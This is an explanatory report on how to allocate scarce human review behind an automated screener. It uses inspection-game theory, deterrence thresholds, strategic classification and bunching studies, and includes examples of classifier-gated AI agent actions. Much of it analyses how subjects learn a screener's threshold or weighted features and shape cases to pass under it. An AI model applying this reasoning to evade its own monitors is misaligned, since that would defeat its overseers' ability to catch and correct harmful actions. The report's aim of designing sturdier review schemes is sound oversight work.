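# Allocating scarce human review when an automated screener decides what gets escalated

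## How screening and human review fit together

Automated screening lets people supervise more activity than they have time to review. Software examines every case, whether a tax return, a benefit claim or a command an AI system is about to run, and sends a small share to human reviewers. The rest go through without human review. The arrangement is popular because the software costs very little per case and a trained reviewer's time is expensive.

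Some of the people, firms and AI systems under supervision would rather avoid review, and they can learn what the software lets through. Game theorists study this problem in the abstract as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules. Nuclear inspectors have faced it in practice for decades, because they cannot measure every item in storage and must allow for a state that knows their methods. Both fields bear on how to allocate a fixed number of human reviews.

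### The pipeline

In this report, the subject is the person, firm or AI system whose cases go through the scheme, and a violation is a case that breaks the rules. The screener is the automated system that gives every case a score, usually an estimate of how likely the case is to be a violation. The score determines whether the case is flagged or passed. Flagged cases join a queue for human review, while passed cases go ahead without it. For example, the office pays the refund, or the computer runs the command.

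The screener can select cases for human review by threshold or by ranking. With a threshold, it flags every case above a fixed score, so the queue grows in weeks when more cases score high. With a ranking, it flags the highest-scoring cases until the queue is full. This keeps the workload level, but the score needed to be flagged changes from week to week, depending on what else came in.

Schemes of this kind are used in very different fields. In the Netherlands, software picks out the tax returns that an official will check by hand, and the rest are assessed automatically, according to *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) by the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a setting for an AI agent that writes software, a classifier checks each action before it runs, and the user gets a prompt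 only if the agent persists with blocked actions. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, a score from AI software decided whether one radiologist or two read a woman's mammogram. A taxpayer may want to avoid the check, whereas a woman who comes for a mammogram wants any cancer found.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an office receives 100,000 cases a week, of which 500 are violations. The base rate, the share of cases that are violations, is 0.5%. The office's reviewers can check 2,000 cases a week. Its screener flags 1,600 cases a week, and 400 of those are violations.

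| | Violations | Clean cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Passed | 100 | 98,300 | 98,400 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The 100 violations in the second row are misses, meaning the screener did not flag them. The 1,200 clean cases in the first row are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations, here 400 out of 1,600, or 25%. The flag probability, *s*, is the chance that the screener flags a given violation, here 400 out of 500, or 80%.

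The screener's precision is only 25%, even though it wrongly flags just 1.2% of clean cases, because clean cases outnumber violations by 199 to one. If violations fell to 50 a week and the screener worked exactly as well as before, it would flag 40 of them along with some 1,200 clean cases, and precision would drop to about 3%. Low precision can therefore result from a bad screener or from a population with few violations, and precision alone is not enough to tell which.

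The screener still helps reviewers find many more violations. If the office picked its 2,000 cases at random instead, it would expect to find ten violations a week. Reviewers using the screener find 400 in their first 1,600 reviews.

That leaves 400 reviews. The office uses them for random draws, which are passed cases picked by chance, whatever their score. The random review rate, *r*, is the share of passed cases reviewed this way, which is 400 out of 98,400, or 0.41%. The example also assumes that a reviewer who opens a violation always recognises it, so the recognition rate, *d*, is 1. Real reviewers miss some violations, and the section on human reviewers drops this assumption.

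One in four flagged cases is a violation, compared with one in 984 passed cases, so the 400 random draws each week find only about two violations every five weeks. A manager under pressure to show results would lower the screener's threshold, flag 400 more cases and stop drawing cases at random. That would be reasonable as long as violations kept looking the way they do now.

### Passing a case is also a decision

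Under EU law, a screener's output can itself count as a decision, even when someone else acts on it. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, which maintained that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing a score is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, if the score plays a "determining role" in the outcome. Article 22 bars, with exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied the ruling to tax returns and concluded that leaving a return out of the manual check is a decision just as selecting it is, because software that labels 1% of applications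 risky has also profiled the other 99%. It added that the ban does not cover leaving a return out, since not being selected has no legal or significant effect on the taxpayer. The EU's AI Act addresses human oversight in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces in its current form. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and override it. The article sets no minimum share of cases that a person must see. Its strictest clause requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, but it covers only matches, not the people the system failed to match. Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2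 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Breast screening, where triage works

The Swedish trial, MASAI, shows what a screener can do under favourable conditions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists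 spot suspicious findings.

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference, 6.1 compared with 5.1, which fell just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate in that analysis was 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

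To learn how many cancers the screening missed, which a higher detection count does not show, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, those found between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support made the rate no more than 20% worse. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

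Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Both figures can be roughly calculated from the rates above. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 were found later, so screening caught 6.4 of 7.95, or 80.5%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

Two features of MASAI limit what we can infer from it about other schemes. The software helped radiologists read the images as well as sorting them, so triage alone does not account for the extra cancers found. Radiologists also read every mammogram, so in the terms of the running example there were no passed cases, only cases that got one review and cases that got two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective cohort study, gives some idea of how many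 cancers a stricter cutoff would have missed. Version 1.7 of the software, the one MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, so a scheme that left every lower-scoring mammogram unread would have missed roughly an eighth of them. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45% with both versions.

Still, the trial's results are a reasonable guide to how the same system would perform next year, because nobody is trying to make it perform worse. A tumour does not change its appearance when a hospital changes how it reads mammograms, and the women being screened have no reason to seek a low score. New equipment or a different population could shift the figures.

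### What changes when subjects adapt

A strategic subject changes behaviour in response to how the scheme chooses cases for review. When subjects are strategic, the flag probability depends on their behaviour as well as on the screener. The 80% in the running example applies to the violations people were committing when it was measured. A subject who learns which violations score low can commit those instead.

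*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models this for an agency that can audit only some of its applicants. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim, and applicants then decide whether to misreport. In the model, a false claim is worth its payment minus the expected penalty, whatever the applicant's true situation, so everyone who lies makes the same false claim or chooses among a few equally profitable ones. Deliberate false claims therefore collect where the audit policy is weakest, instead of being scattered across the claims as honest mistakes would be. This makes an average detection rate measured before applicants adapt a poor guide to the rate afterward.

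In the running example, suppose that all 500 violations come from subjects who have learned to stay below the cut. The screener works by ranking cases, so it still flags 1,600, all of them false alarms. The 400 random draws find about two violations a week. If the office had switched off the screener and drawn all 2,000 cases at random, it would have found about ten. A screener that every violator can evade is worse than no screener because it uses up reviews on clean cases.

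Full adaptation is an extreme case. Many violations are slips by people who have never thought about the screener, and it will keep catching those. Partial adaptation may be more misleading in practice. If half the violators adapt, reviewers find about 200 violations a week instead of 400, and an office that judges by what its reviewers find could easily mistake the drop for better compliance. The total of 500 violations may also rise, since some subjects who followed the rules when the screener caught four in five violations may start breaking them.

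A subject who is never flagged can be caught only through the random draw, so the chance of detecting a single violation is *r* times *d*. This is the detection floor, which is 0.41% in the example, or one in 246. It deters a subject only if it reaches the deterrence threshold, the detection probability at which violating stops being worthwhile.

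## Working out what review rate deters a violation

Whether a 0.41% chance of detection deters anyone depends on what the subject stands to gain and lose. Take a subject who is deciding whether to commit one violation. If it goes undetected, the subject gains *g*. If a reviewer detects it, the subject ends up worse off by *L* than if they had complied. With a detection probability of *p*, the violation is worth on average

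(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

Compliance is worth zero, so setting the expression to zero and solving for *p* gives the deterrence threshold, *g*/(*g* + *L*). The subject profits on average from violating when the detection probability is below this threshold and loses when it is above.

Suppose *g* is 1 and *L* is 9 in the running example. The threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. At that rate, a subject who violates ten times will, on average, gain 1 nine times and lose 9 once, and so break even. Only the ratio of *L* to *g* matters, so the units can be euros or anything else the subject cares about.

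*L* is the fine if the office also recovers the gain, and the fine minus the gain if violators keep it. *L* also includes losses from a revoked licence, a damaged reputation and missed future business. The formula assumes that subjects consider only the average outcome. A subject who dislikes risk will stop at a detection probability below the threshold, while one who enjoys risk may continue above it.

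The same condition appears in arms control. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers a state that may be tempted to break a treaty it has signed. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below a limit, which falls as the gain from cheating grows relative to the sanction. With a gain of 1 and a sanction of 9, the limit is 90%, which is equivalent to the 10% threshold for detection.

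### The inspector's side of the game

So far we have treated the detection probability as fixed, but an inspector chooses it. The inspection game models this choice together with the subject's choice of whether to comply. In its simplest form, there is one case. The inspector either reviews it or does not, the subject either complies or violates, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The inspector loses *k* by reviewing, and a review always exposes a violation in time to prevent the harm. If a violation goes unreviewed, the inspector loses *h*, which is more than *k*.

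| | Subject complies | Subject violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reviews | Inspector: −*k*; subject: 0 | Inspector: −*k*; subject: −*L* |
| Inspector does not review | Inspector: 0; subject: 0 | Inspector: −*h*; subject: *g* |

In every cell, one of the two would do better by switching, so each side can exploit any fixed plan it can predict from the other. If the inspector always reviews, the subject complies. But if the subject always complies, reviews waste money and the inspector stops. The subject then violates, which gives the inspector a reason to start reviewing again.

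The only stable outcome is for the inspector and the subject to each act at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium. The inspector has to review at the rate that makes the subject indifferent, which is *g*/(*g* + *L*), or 10%. The subject has to violate at the rate *v* that makes the inspector indifferent between a certain loss of *k* from reviewing and the risk of losing *h* to a missed violation. That means *k* = *v* × *h*, so *v* = *k*/*h*. If *h* is 200 times *k*, the equilibrium violation rate is 1/200, or 0.5%, which is the base rate in the running example.

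The model can describe a real population even if no subject chooses at random. If 0.5% of cases are violations and the inspector cannot tell which, the inspector is in the same position as when facing one subject who violates at random 0.5% of the time.

Oddly, the violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs, and the review rate depends only on the subject's gains and losses. This is because each side's rate has to leave the other side indifferent between its options. If violations fell below one in 200, reviews would cost more than they saved, so the inspector would cut them and violations would rise again.

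### Announcing the rate in advance

The inspector can do much better by fixing the review rate and telling the subject, which game theorists call commitment or inspector leadership. Michael Maschler observed in 1966 that an inspector who commits to essentially the same random strategy as before can get full compliance from a subject who would otherwise violate some of the time. Exactly at the threshold, the subject is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent subject does what suits the inspector, and noted that a rate very slightly above the threshold makes this assumption unnecessary. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir later turned this into a formal equilibrium argument. Von Stengel (2014) proves the result in *Recursive Inspection Games* for a general game with two choices on each side.

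In the example, committing to a review rate in advance greatly reduces the inspector's total cost. Suppose a review costs 1, a missed violation costs 200, and there are 100,000 cases with no screener. Without commitment, the inspector carries out 10,000 reviews and misses 450 of the 500 violations. The reviews cost 10,000 and the missed violations 90,000, for a total of 100,000. With an announced rate of 10.1%, subjects comply, so the inspector's only cost is 10,100 for reviews, which is 100 more than before. Subjects are no worse off, since on average they were only breaking even on their violations.

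The inspector can announce the review rate without revealing which cases will be reviewed. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel", or any other randomising device with a probability that the subject can verify. Only the inspector can lead by announcing a strategy, because a subject who must follow the rules cannot openly declare a plan to break them. *Inspection games*, a handbook survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), treats leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems for much the same reason it is useful here. The inspector aims to deter violations, and a secret review rate can deter only those who happen to guess it.

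Keeping to an announced review rate is harder than announcing it, because once the rate works, reviewers stop finding violations and every review looks like a waste. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) opens with the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which in the early 2000s began to rely more on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft to save money. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all its own work, and two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

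Random reviews are especially easy to cut unnoticed, because a subject who escapes review cannot tell a lower rate from good luck. Wagner and Knoepfle find that an inspector who cannot commit to an inspection policy does best with scheduled inspections, since anyone can notice a missed appointment. Their result depends on compliance being a lasting condition, so that an inspection today reveals neglect last month. It would not apply to a screener that sorts separate cases, such as refund claims, where reviewing this week's claim reveals nothing about last week's. Wagner and Knoepfle also point to two arrangements already in use for inspectors who want to keep the advantages of randomness. In the first, one body plans the inspections and another carries them out. In the second, the inspector publishes sampling records that outsiders can check.

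How managers judge the reviewers also matters. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper, an authority delegates monitoring and can observe only the number of offenders detected. A low count might mean that thorough monitoring has deterred nearly everyone or that lax monitoring is missing nearly everyone. When different levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can get the monitor to exert only the lowest of them. An office that wants its reviewers to keep to the announced rate should therefore count the random draws they complete, and should not reduce the number of draws because they turn up no violations.

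### Allowing for false alarms

A clean case can also cause trouble for the subject. The office may delay a payment, demand documents or, at worst, impose a penalty by mistake. If a compliant subject has a probability *α* of suffering a false alarm that costs them *f*, compliance is worth −*αf* instead of zero. The deterrence threshold rises to

(*g* + *αf*)/(*g* + *L*)

In the running example, the screener flags 1.2% of clean cases. If the subject loses 1 from each false alarm, the threshold rises only from 10% to 10.1%. If each false alarm led to the full loss of 9, the threshold would be 11.1%. Clearing clean cases quickly and accurately is therefore fairer to subjects and also helps slightly with deterrence.

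False alarms have a larger effect on the inspector's incentives. Avenhaus first describes a version of the game where verification is free and never raises a false alarm, though it can miss a violation. Compliance is stable in that version if the detection probability is high enough. When false alarms harm both sides, compliance is no longer stable. An inspector who expects compliance would rather not verify, because verification could then produce only false alarms.

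Commitment solves this too. In Avenhaus's leadership version, the inspector always verifies and announces how sensitive the test will be. A more sensitive test detects more violations but raises more false alarms. The inspector's best choice is the least sensitive setting at which complying is still in the subject's interest, and in equilibrium the subject complies. This is an argument for setting a screener's threshold based on subjects' incentives as well as accuracy on past cases.

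### Adding the screener

In the running example, reviewing 10% of cases at random, as announced, would take 10,000 reviews a week, but the office can do only 2,000. A screener can make up the difference because it raises the chance that a violation is reviewed without raising it much for clean cases.

A violation can reach a human in two ways. The screener flags it with probability *s*. If it does not, which has probability 1 − *s*, the case may still come up in the random draw, with probability *r*. In both situations the reviewer recognises the violation with probability *d*. The detection probability is therefore

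*d* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*]

When *s* is zero, only *d* × *r* is left, which is the detection floor. The table applies the formula to the running example, with *d* and *g* both equal to 1. The last column gives the loss needed to lower the deterrence threshold to the detection probability.

| Situation | Detection probability | Smallest *L* that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of the usual kind (*s* = 0.8) | 80.1% | 0.25 |
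| Low-scoring violation (*s* = 0.05) | 5.4% | 17.6 |
| Violation the screener never flags (*s* = 0) | 0.41% | 245 |
| Screener off, all 2,000 reviews random | 2% | 49 |

With *L* at 9, a subject who commits the usual kind of violation can expect a large loss. The screener flags these violations far more often than deterrence requires, since with the 400 random draws, any flag probability above about 9.6% would be enough. But a subject who has found a kind of violation that the screener flags only one time in 20 faces a detection probability of 5.4% and can expect to gain.

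To get from 5.4% back to 10% with random draws, the office would have to review about 5.3% of passed cases, or some 5,200 a week. That is 2.6 times its total capacity, not counting flagged cases. If the screener never flags the violation, the office would need 9,840 random reviews a week. Random draws at a rate the office can staff cannot replace a screener that has stopped working against strategic subjects, at least when the loss is only nine times the gain.

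The comparison assumes that the low-scoring violation is worth as much as the usual one. It will often be worth less, because a subject may have to claim a smaller sum or leave out the most profitable step to keep the score down. If evasion halves the gain to 0.5 and the loss stays at 9, the threshold falls to 5.3%, and a detection probability of 5.4% is just enough to deter the violation. So an office needs to know how profitable low-scoring violations are, as well as how many the screener misses.

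Reviewers' mistakes reduce every detection rate in the table in proportion. If reviewers recognise only half the violations they see, detection of the usual kind drops to 40%, which is still more than enough to deter it. Detection of the low-scoring kind drops to 2.7%, and the loss needed to deter it doubles to about 36.

Fixed capacity also prevents the increase in reviews that held violations at 0.5% in the simple game. There, more violations led to more reviews until violating was no longer worthwhile, but an office already doing all the reviews it can cannot add more. If the detection probability stays at 5.4% and the threshold is 10%, nothing in the model deters any subject who knows about the low-scoring violation from committing it.

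### Does a higher penalty help?

If reviews are scarce, raising *L* is an alternative. Doubling it from 9 to 18 would deter the low-scoring violation in the table without extra reviews.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that this reasoning is a mistake. He calls it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a thinking opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. In his game between police and drivers, a higher fine for speeding reduces speeding at first. The police respond by patrolling less, drivers speed up again, and the violation rate returns to its old level with fewer patrols. Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect in the model.

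The same happens in the payoff table above. Raising *L* from 9 to 19 lowers the equilibrium review rate from 10% to 5%, but the violation rate stays at *k*/*h*, or 0.5%. Reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs. For instance, halving the cost of a review would halve the violation rate.

Other political scientists objected that the model is too simple. In a published exchange, *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco argues that the players should meet repeatedly. The exchange also covers whether two players are enough. For a review scheme, the more important limit is that Tsebelis's model leaves the inspector free to review less. If a budget, a law or a public commitment fixes the review rate, a higher penalty lowers the rate needed for deterrence, and no cut in reviews offsets that. Tsebelis's result is best read as a warning about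 offices that treat a tougher penalty as a reason to review less.

The result also depends on who receives the fine. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator collects the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare dodging. It also halves the rate of checks, which equals the fare divided by the fine. In the model, income from fines exactly covers the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost, even though the rate of checks was close to the model's. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often spot the inspectors before they can be checked.

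### What people do in the laboratory

Heiko Rauhut tested Tsebelis's claim directly in an experiment with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig, described in Rauhut and Junker (2009), *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Participants earned money in a quiz, then played in groups of four that were reshuffled every round. In each group, two players could steal from each other, and the other two each inspected one of them. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a thief.

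The punishment was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. The order varied between sessions so that practice could not explain the difference. Caught thieves kept their 5 points, so *L* was 1 or 20. The theory predicts inspection rates of 83% under the low punishment and 20% under the high one, and a theft rate of 50% under both.

In Rauhut (2006), *Crime and Punishment*, a presentation of the same data, higher punishment reduced theft by 21 percentage points, where the theory predicts no change, and inspection by 15 points, where it predicts a drop of 63. Inspectors checked too little when punishment was low, which thieves exploited, and too much when it was high, which hurt thieves. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that participants learned slowly. Rauhut and Junker's simulations likewise suggest that punishment deterred theft because people did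 not reason as far as the equilibrium requires.

A later experiment with 200 participants, reported in Rauhut's *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), varied the inspectors' incentives instead. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict. In both experiments people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents', whereas at equilibrium only the opponents' payoffs affect a person's choices.

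In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines for people who broke a standard with bonuses for people who met it. Standard theory predicts that in their game fines deter violations and bonuses encourage them. This follows if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because a bonus makes it more expensive to inspect someone who has complied. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

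These results favour the ordinary view that penalties work, but Rauhut's experiment was fairly short. Participants had 15 rounds at each punishment level and about 5 euros at stake. An enforcement agency has years to notice that violations are down and move its staff elsewhere, and organised violators have much more reason to work out the odds. Over that time, behaviour could come closer to Tsebelis's prediction.

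### When deterrence fails

A detection probability can deter only those who have some idea of what it is. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an online game with 675 participants in groups of three. One player in each group could take money meant for a charity, and saw the size of the sanction but not the detection probability. When somebody had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers picked higher detection probabilities for higher sanctions, the opposite of what Tsebelis's argument would suggest. But potential takers' estimates of the detection probability were about the same whatever the sanction. An office that doubles its random draws should not expect much deterrence from them until it tells people.

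Khadjavi's *Deterrence works for criminals* discusses an earlier survey in which most prisoners seemed to know little about the likelihood or severity of punishment. Khadjavi then ran a stealing experiment in a women's prison in northern Germany to separate lack of information from lack of rational calculation, and concluded that deterrence can work on offenders too. If so, announcing the review rate may do more to deter violations than raising it.

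Penalties are also limited, because the law may cap a fine and nobody can pay more than they have. If the most a subject can lose is 9, the 0.41% floor deters only violations worth less than about 0.037, a small fraction of the gain of 1 in the example. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the subject can end the relationship by taking a fixed loss, which puts a ceiling on any penalty. If that ceiling is too low, the subject makes no effort to comply even when the inspector can see everything. Very high penalties can also fail. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) describes how higher fines may make people less willing to impose them when it is unclear what the law requires.

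For many subjects, most of *L* is the loss of future dealings. Suppose that the fine in the running example is 1 and the other 8 is business the subject would lose after being banned. Someone who never intended to come back, such as a fraudster who opens an account for a single transaction, loses only the 1, so their threshold is 50% rather than 10%. The same is true of a firm on the edge of bankruptcy, except that it may not even pay the fine. In that case *L* is zero and the threshold is 100%, which no sampling scheme can reach.

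It is not settled what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. Its operator can shut it down, retrain it or remove its permissions. Whether any of these acts as a penalty depends on what the agent is trying to achieve and whether the prospect of it affects what the agent does beforehand. Retraining after a violation may well change later behaviour, but this is correction rather than deterrence, since it can work on a system that never took the risk of review into account. A fine falls on the company that runs the agent, so the threshold review rate can be calculated for the company's decision about how carefully to build and supervise the agent, but not for the agent's own choice of action.

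If an office can't justify a value for *L*, it should plan as if the agent cannot be deterred. Reviews are then worth doing only if they stop harm before it happens or reveal a fault that the operator can fix. The formula *d* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*] still gives the chance of catching a violation, but the office no longer has a threshold above which it can expect violations to stop.

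## Finding out what subjects can predict and how they respond

In the running example, the screener flags the usual kind of violation 80% of the time and a low-scoring kind only 5% of the time. How many subjects discover a low-scoring kind depends on what they can learn about the screener, and whether they then use it depends on what they would have to give up to do so. A designer can start by listing what subjects can learn and what they would do with each piece of knowledge.

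| What subjects can learn | How behaviour shifts | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Cases move to just below it | Too many cases just below the threshold, too few just above |
| The features that count | Subjects alter those features, or switch to kinds of case that attract fewer checks | Scored features improve while related facts stay the same; lightly checked kinds of case become more common |
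| The timing of checks | Subjects comply when they expect a check | An independent measure differs between checked and unchecked periods |
| What happened to their own past cases | Subjects repeat what passed and drop what did not | Experienced subjects score lower than new ones; each further check has less effect |

Most of these signs appear among passed cases, so an office that keeps records only of flagged cases will miss them. It needs to record the score, date and main features of every case, preferably starting before subjects know about the screener.

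### When it pays to change a case

Computer scientists study this kind of response as strategic classification, following a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and co-authors. In the basic model, the designer announces a rule for classifying cases, and each subject can then change the features of their case at a cost. Write *x* for the features the case starts with, *x*′ for the features it has when the screener sees it, and *c*(*x*, *x*′) for the cost of the change. Suppose a pass is worth *b* more to the subject than a flag. A subject who expects a flag will change the case if some *x*′ would pass and

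*c*(*x*, *x*′) < *b*

If several changes would work, the subject picks the one that takes the least effort. Subjects change nothing if their cases already pass or are so far above the threshold that getting below it would take more effort than *b*. The changed cases therefore come from a limited range above the threshold, and they tend to land just below it because going further takes more effort.

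Many screeners score cases by adding up weighted features. Suppose a case must lose *m* points to pass, and changing feature *j* by one unit costs the subject *c*ⱼ and lowers the score by *w*ⱼ. Passing by changing only that feature costs *m* × *c*ⱼ/*w*ⱼ. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that if costs rise in proportion to the size of the change, the subject can do no better than to change a single feature. That feature has the lowest ratio of cost to weight, so a designer can rank features by this ratio to see where evasion is most likely.

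In the running example, a subject can comply instead of evading the screener, for a payoff of zero. A violation that passes the screener still faces the random draw. With a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and a random review rate of 0.41%, it is worth 0.9959 × 1 − 0.0041 × 9, or about 0.96. The subject will therefore spend up to 0.96, nearly the whole gain, on getting a violation below the threshold. The general formula for this limit is *g* − *r* × *d* × (*g* + *L*). Raising the random review rate to 5% would lower the limit to 0.5, so random draws also discourage subjects from trying to evade the screener.

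Compliant subjects also have a reason to change their cases, so a change is not evidence of a violation. If a false alarm causes a loss of 1, someone with a clean case that the screener would flag will accept a loss of up to about 1 to avoid it.

### Faking and real improvement

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti distinguish two ways a subject can get a better result. Honest improvement changes the subject's true features, while gaming changes only the features the decision maker observes. In their example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can raise their income or overstate it. They can earn the credential but not forge it, and they can misreport their assets but not improve them.

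One applicant needs one more point to get a loan worth 1. Earning the credential would cost 0.6, raising income 0.8, overstating income 0.3, and overstating assets 0.2. An applicant caught lying ends up 2 worse off than one who gets the loan. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, the risk adds 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, to the cost of each lie. Overstating assets then costs 0.3, still the cheapest option, so the applicant lies. If the lender detects 40%, the risk adds 0.8, so both lies cost at least 1 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

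The applicant stops faking when the expected penalty matches the saving from faking. For assets, the saving is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4, so a detection rate of 20% is enough. For income, the saving is 0.3, and 15% is enough. A useful feature that is easy to fake can therefore stay in the score if somebody verifies it often enough. Without verification, the designer would have to give the feature less weight or drop it, which would hurt the honest applicants it helps. Dividing checks among several such features is harder, and the next section covers it.

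The result would not hold if earning the credential and raising income both cost more than the loan was worth, because strict checks would then make the applicant give up instead of improving. The model also assumes that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one.

France weakened verification for its wealth tax by reducing the information that people below a certain level of wealth had to report. Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2024), in *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*, find that reported wealth then fell sharply, with annual growth rates on average 20% lower among the taxpayers affected. They attribute the fall to easier evasion.

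To tell faking from real change, an office can compare a scored feature with a related fact that subjects have less reason to alter. *The Efficiency Costs of Tax Enforcement* does this for Spanish firms, which face stricter enforcement above a revenue threshold. Firms that stay just below the threshold cut their reported revenue by between 1.4% and 7.5%, but reported input costs do not respond significantly to the stricter enforcement. This suggests that the firms are mostly under-reporting sales rather than selling less.

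Some subjects change the behavior that the screener measures without reducing the harm. Someone who splits a large cash deposit into several small ones really does make small deposits, and a factory that cuts output on the day of a pollution test really does emit less that day. Every recorded feature is accurate, but the money still gets laundered and the pollution returns the next day. An office can't detect these responses by verifying features, so it has to check whether the harm has fallen.

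### Bunching below a known threshold

Bunching is a pile-up of cases on the side of a threshold that subjects prefer. In a well-known example, a US law of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums to stay under the limit, and Congress outlawed the practice, known as structuring or smurfing, in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023, *Searching for Smurfs*). FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, treats structuring as a warning sign in itself. Under its guidance, *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, banks should report deposits that a customer deliberately keeps under $10,000, if the sums are large enough.

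To measure bunching, economists count cases in narrow bins and fit a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold. They use the curve to estimate how many cases would have fallen near the threshold if nobody had reacted to it, then compare that estimate with the actual count.

*How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) applied this method to cryptocurrency trades at 22 exchanges during two months of 2020. International standards required exchanges to screen customers who traded at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries required exchanges to screen every customer, and others did not yet require any screening. Trades bunched below the threshold at exchanges that applied it, but not at exchanges that screened everyone or no one.

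For most currency pairs with bunching, the excess was two to three times the number of trades expected in a single 10-dollar bin, and for Bitcoin-to-yen trades it was eight times. Nershi describes this as two to eight times more trades than expected. But the excess covers all ten bins below the limit, so that range had roughly 20% to 80% more trades than expected.

Trades cluster at round numbers even without a rule, so Nershi also looked just below 500 and 1,500, where no rule applied. Exchanges with the 1,000 limit mostly showed no bunching below those amounts, except in Ethereum-to-yen trades, which bunched there and not at the real limit. The British Virgin Islands offers better evidence because it introduced the limit during the study. The share of trades just below the limit rose at exchanges there and did not change at unregulated ones. Bachas, Higgins and Jensen (2020) found the reverse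 change in Mexico, where firms' monthly cash deposits bunched at the exemption limit of a tax on cash deposits and stopped bunching when Mexico repealed the tax.

Bunching shows that subjects know about a threshold and would rather be on one side of it, but it does not show why. Nershi cannot link any particular trade to a crime. *Irrational Bunching* (Zanoni, Carrillo-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) studies self-employed taxpayers who bunch just below the income at which a more complex tax regime replaces a simple one. Some of these taxpayers may only want to avoid the paperwork. An office that finds bunching should review a sample of those cases before drawing conclusions about them.

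Bunching is also harder to see if the screener ranks cases, because the score needed for a flag changes from week to week. Subjects who want to be sure of avoiding a flag have to aim well below that score, which spreads their scores over a wider range.

### Choosing the kind of case with fewer checks

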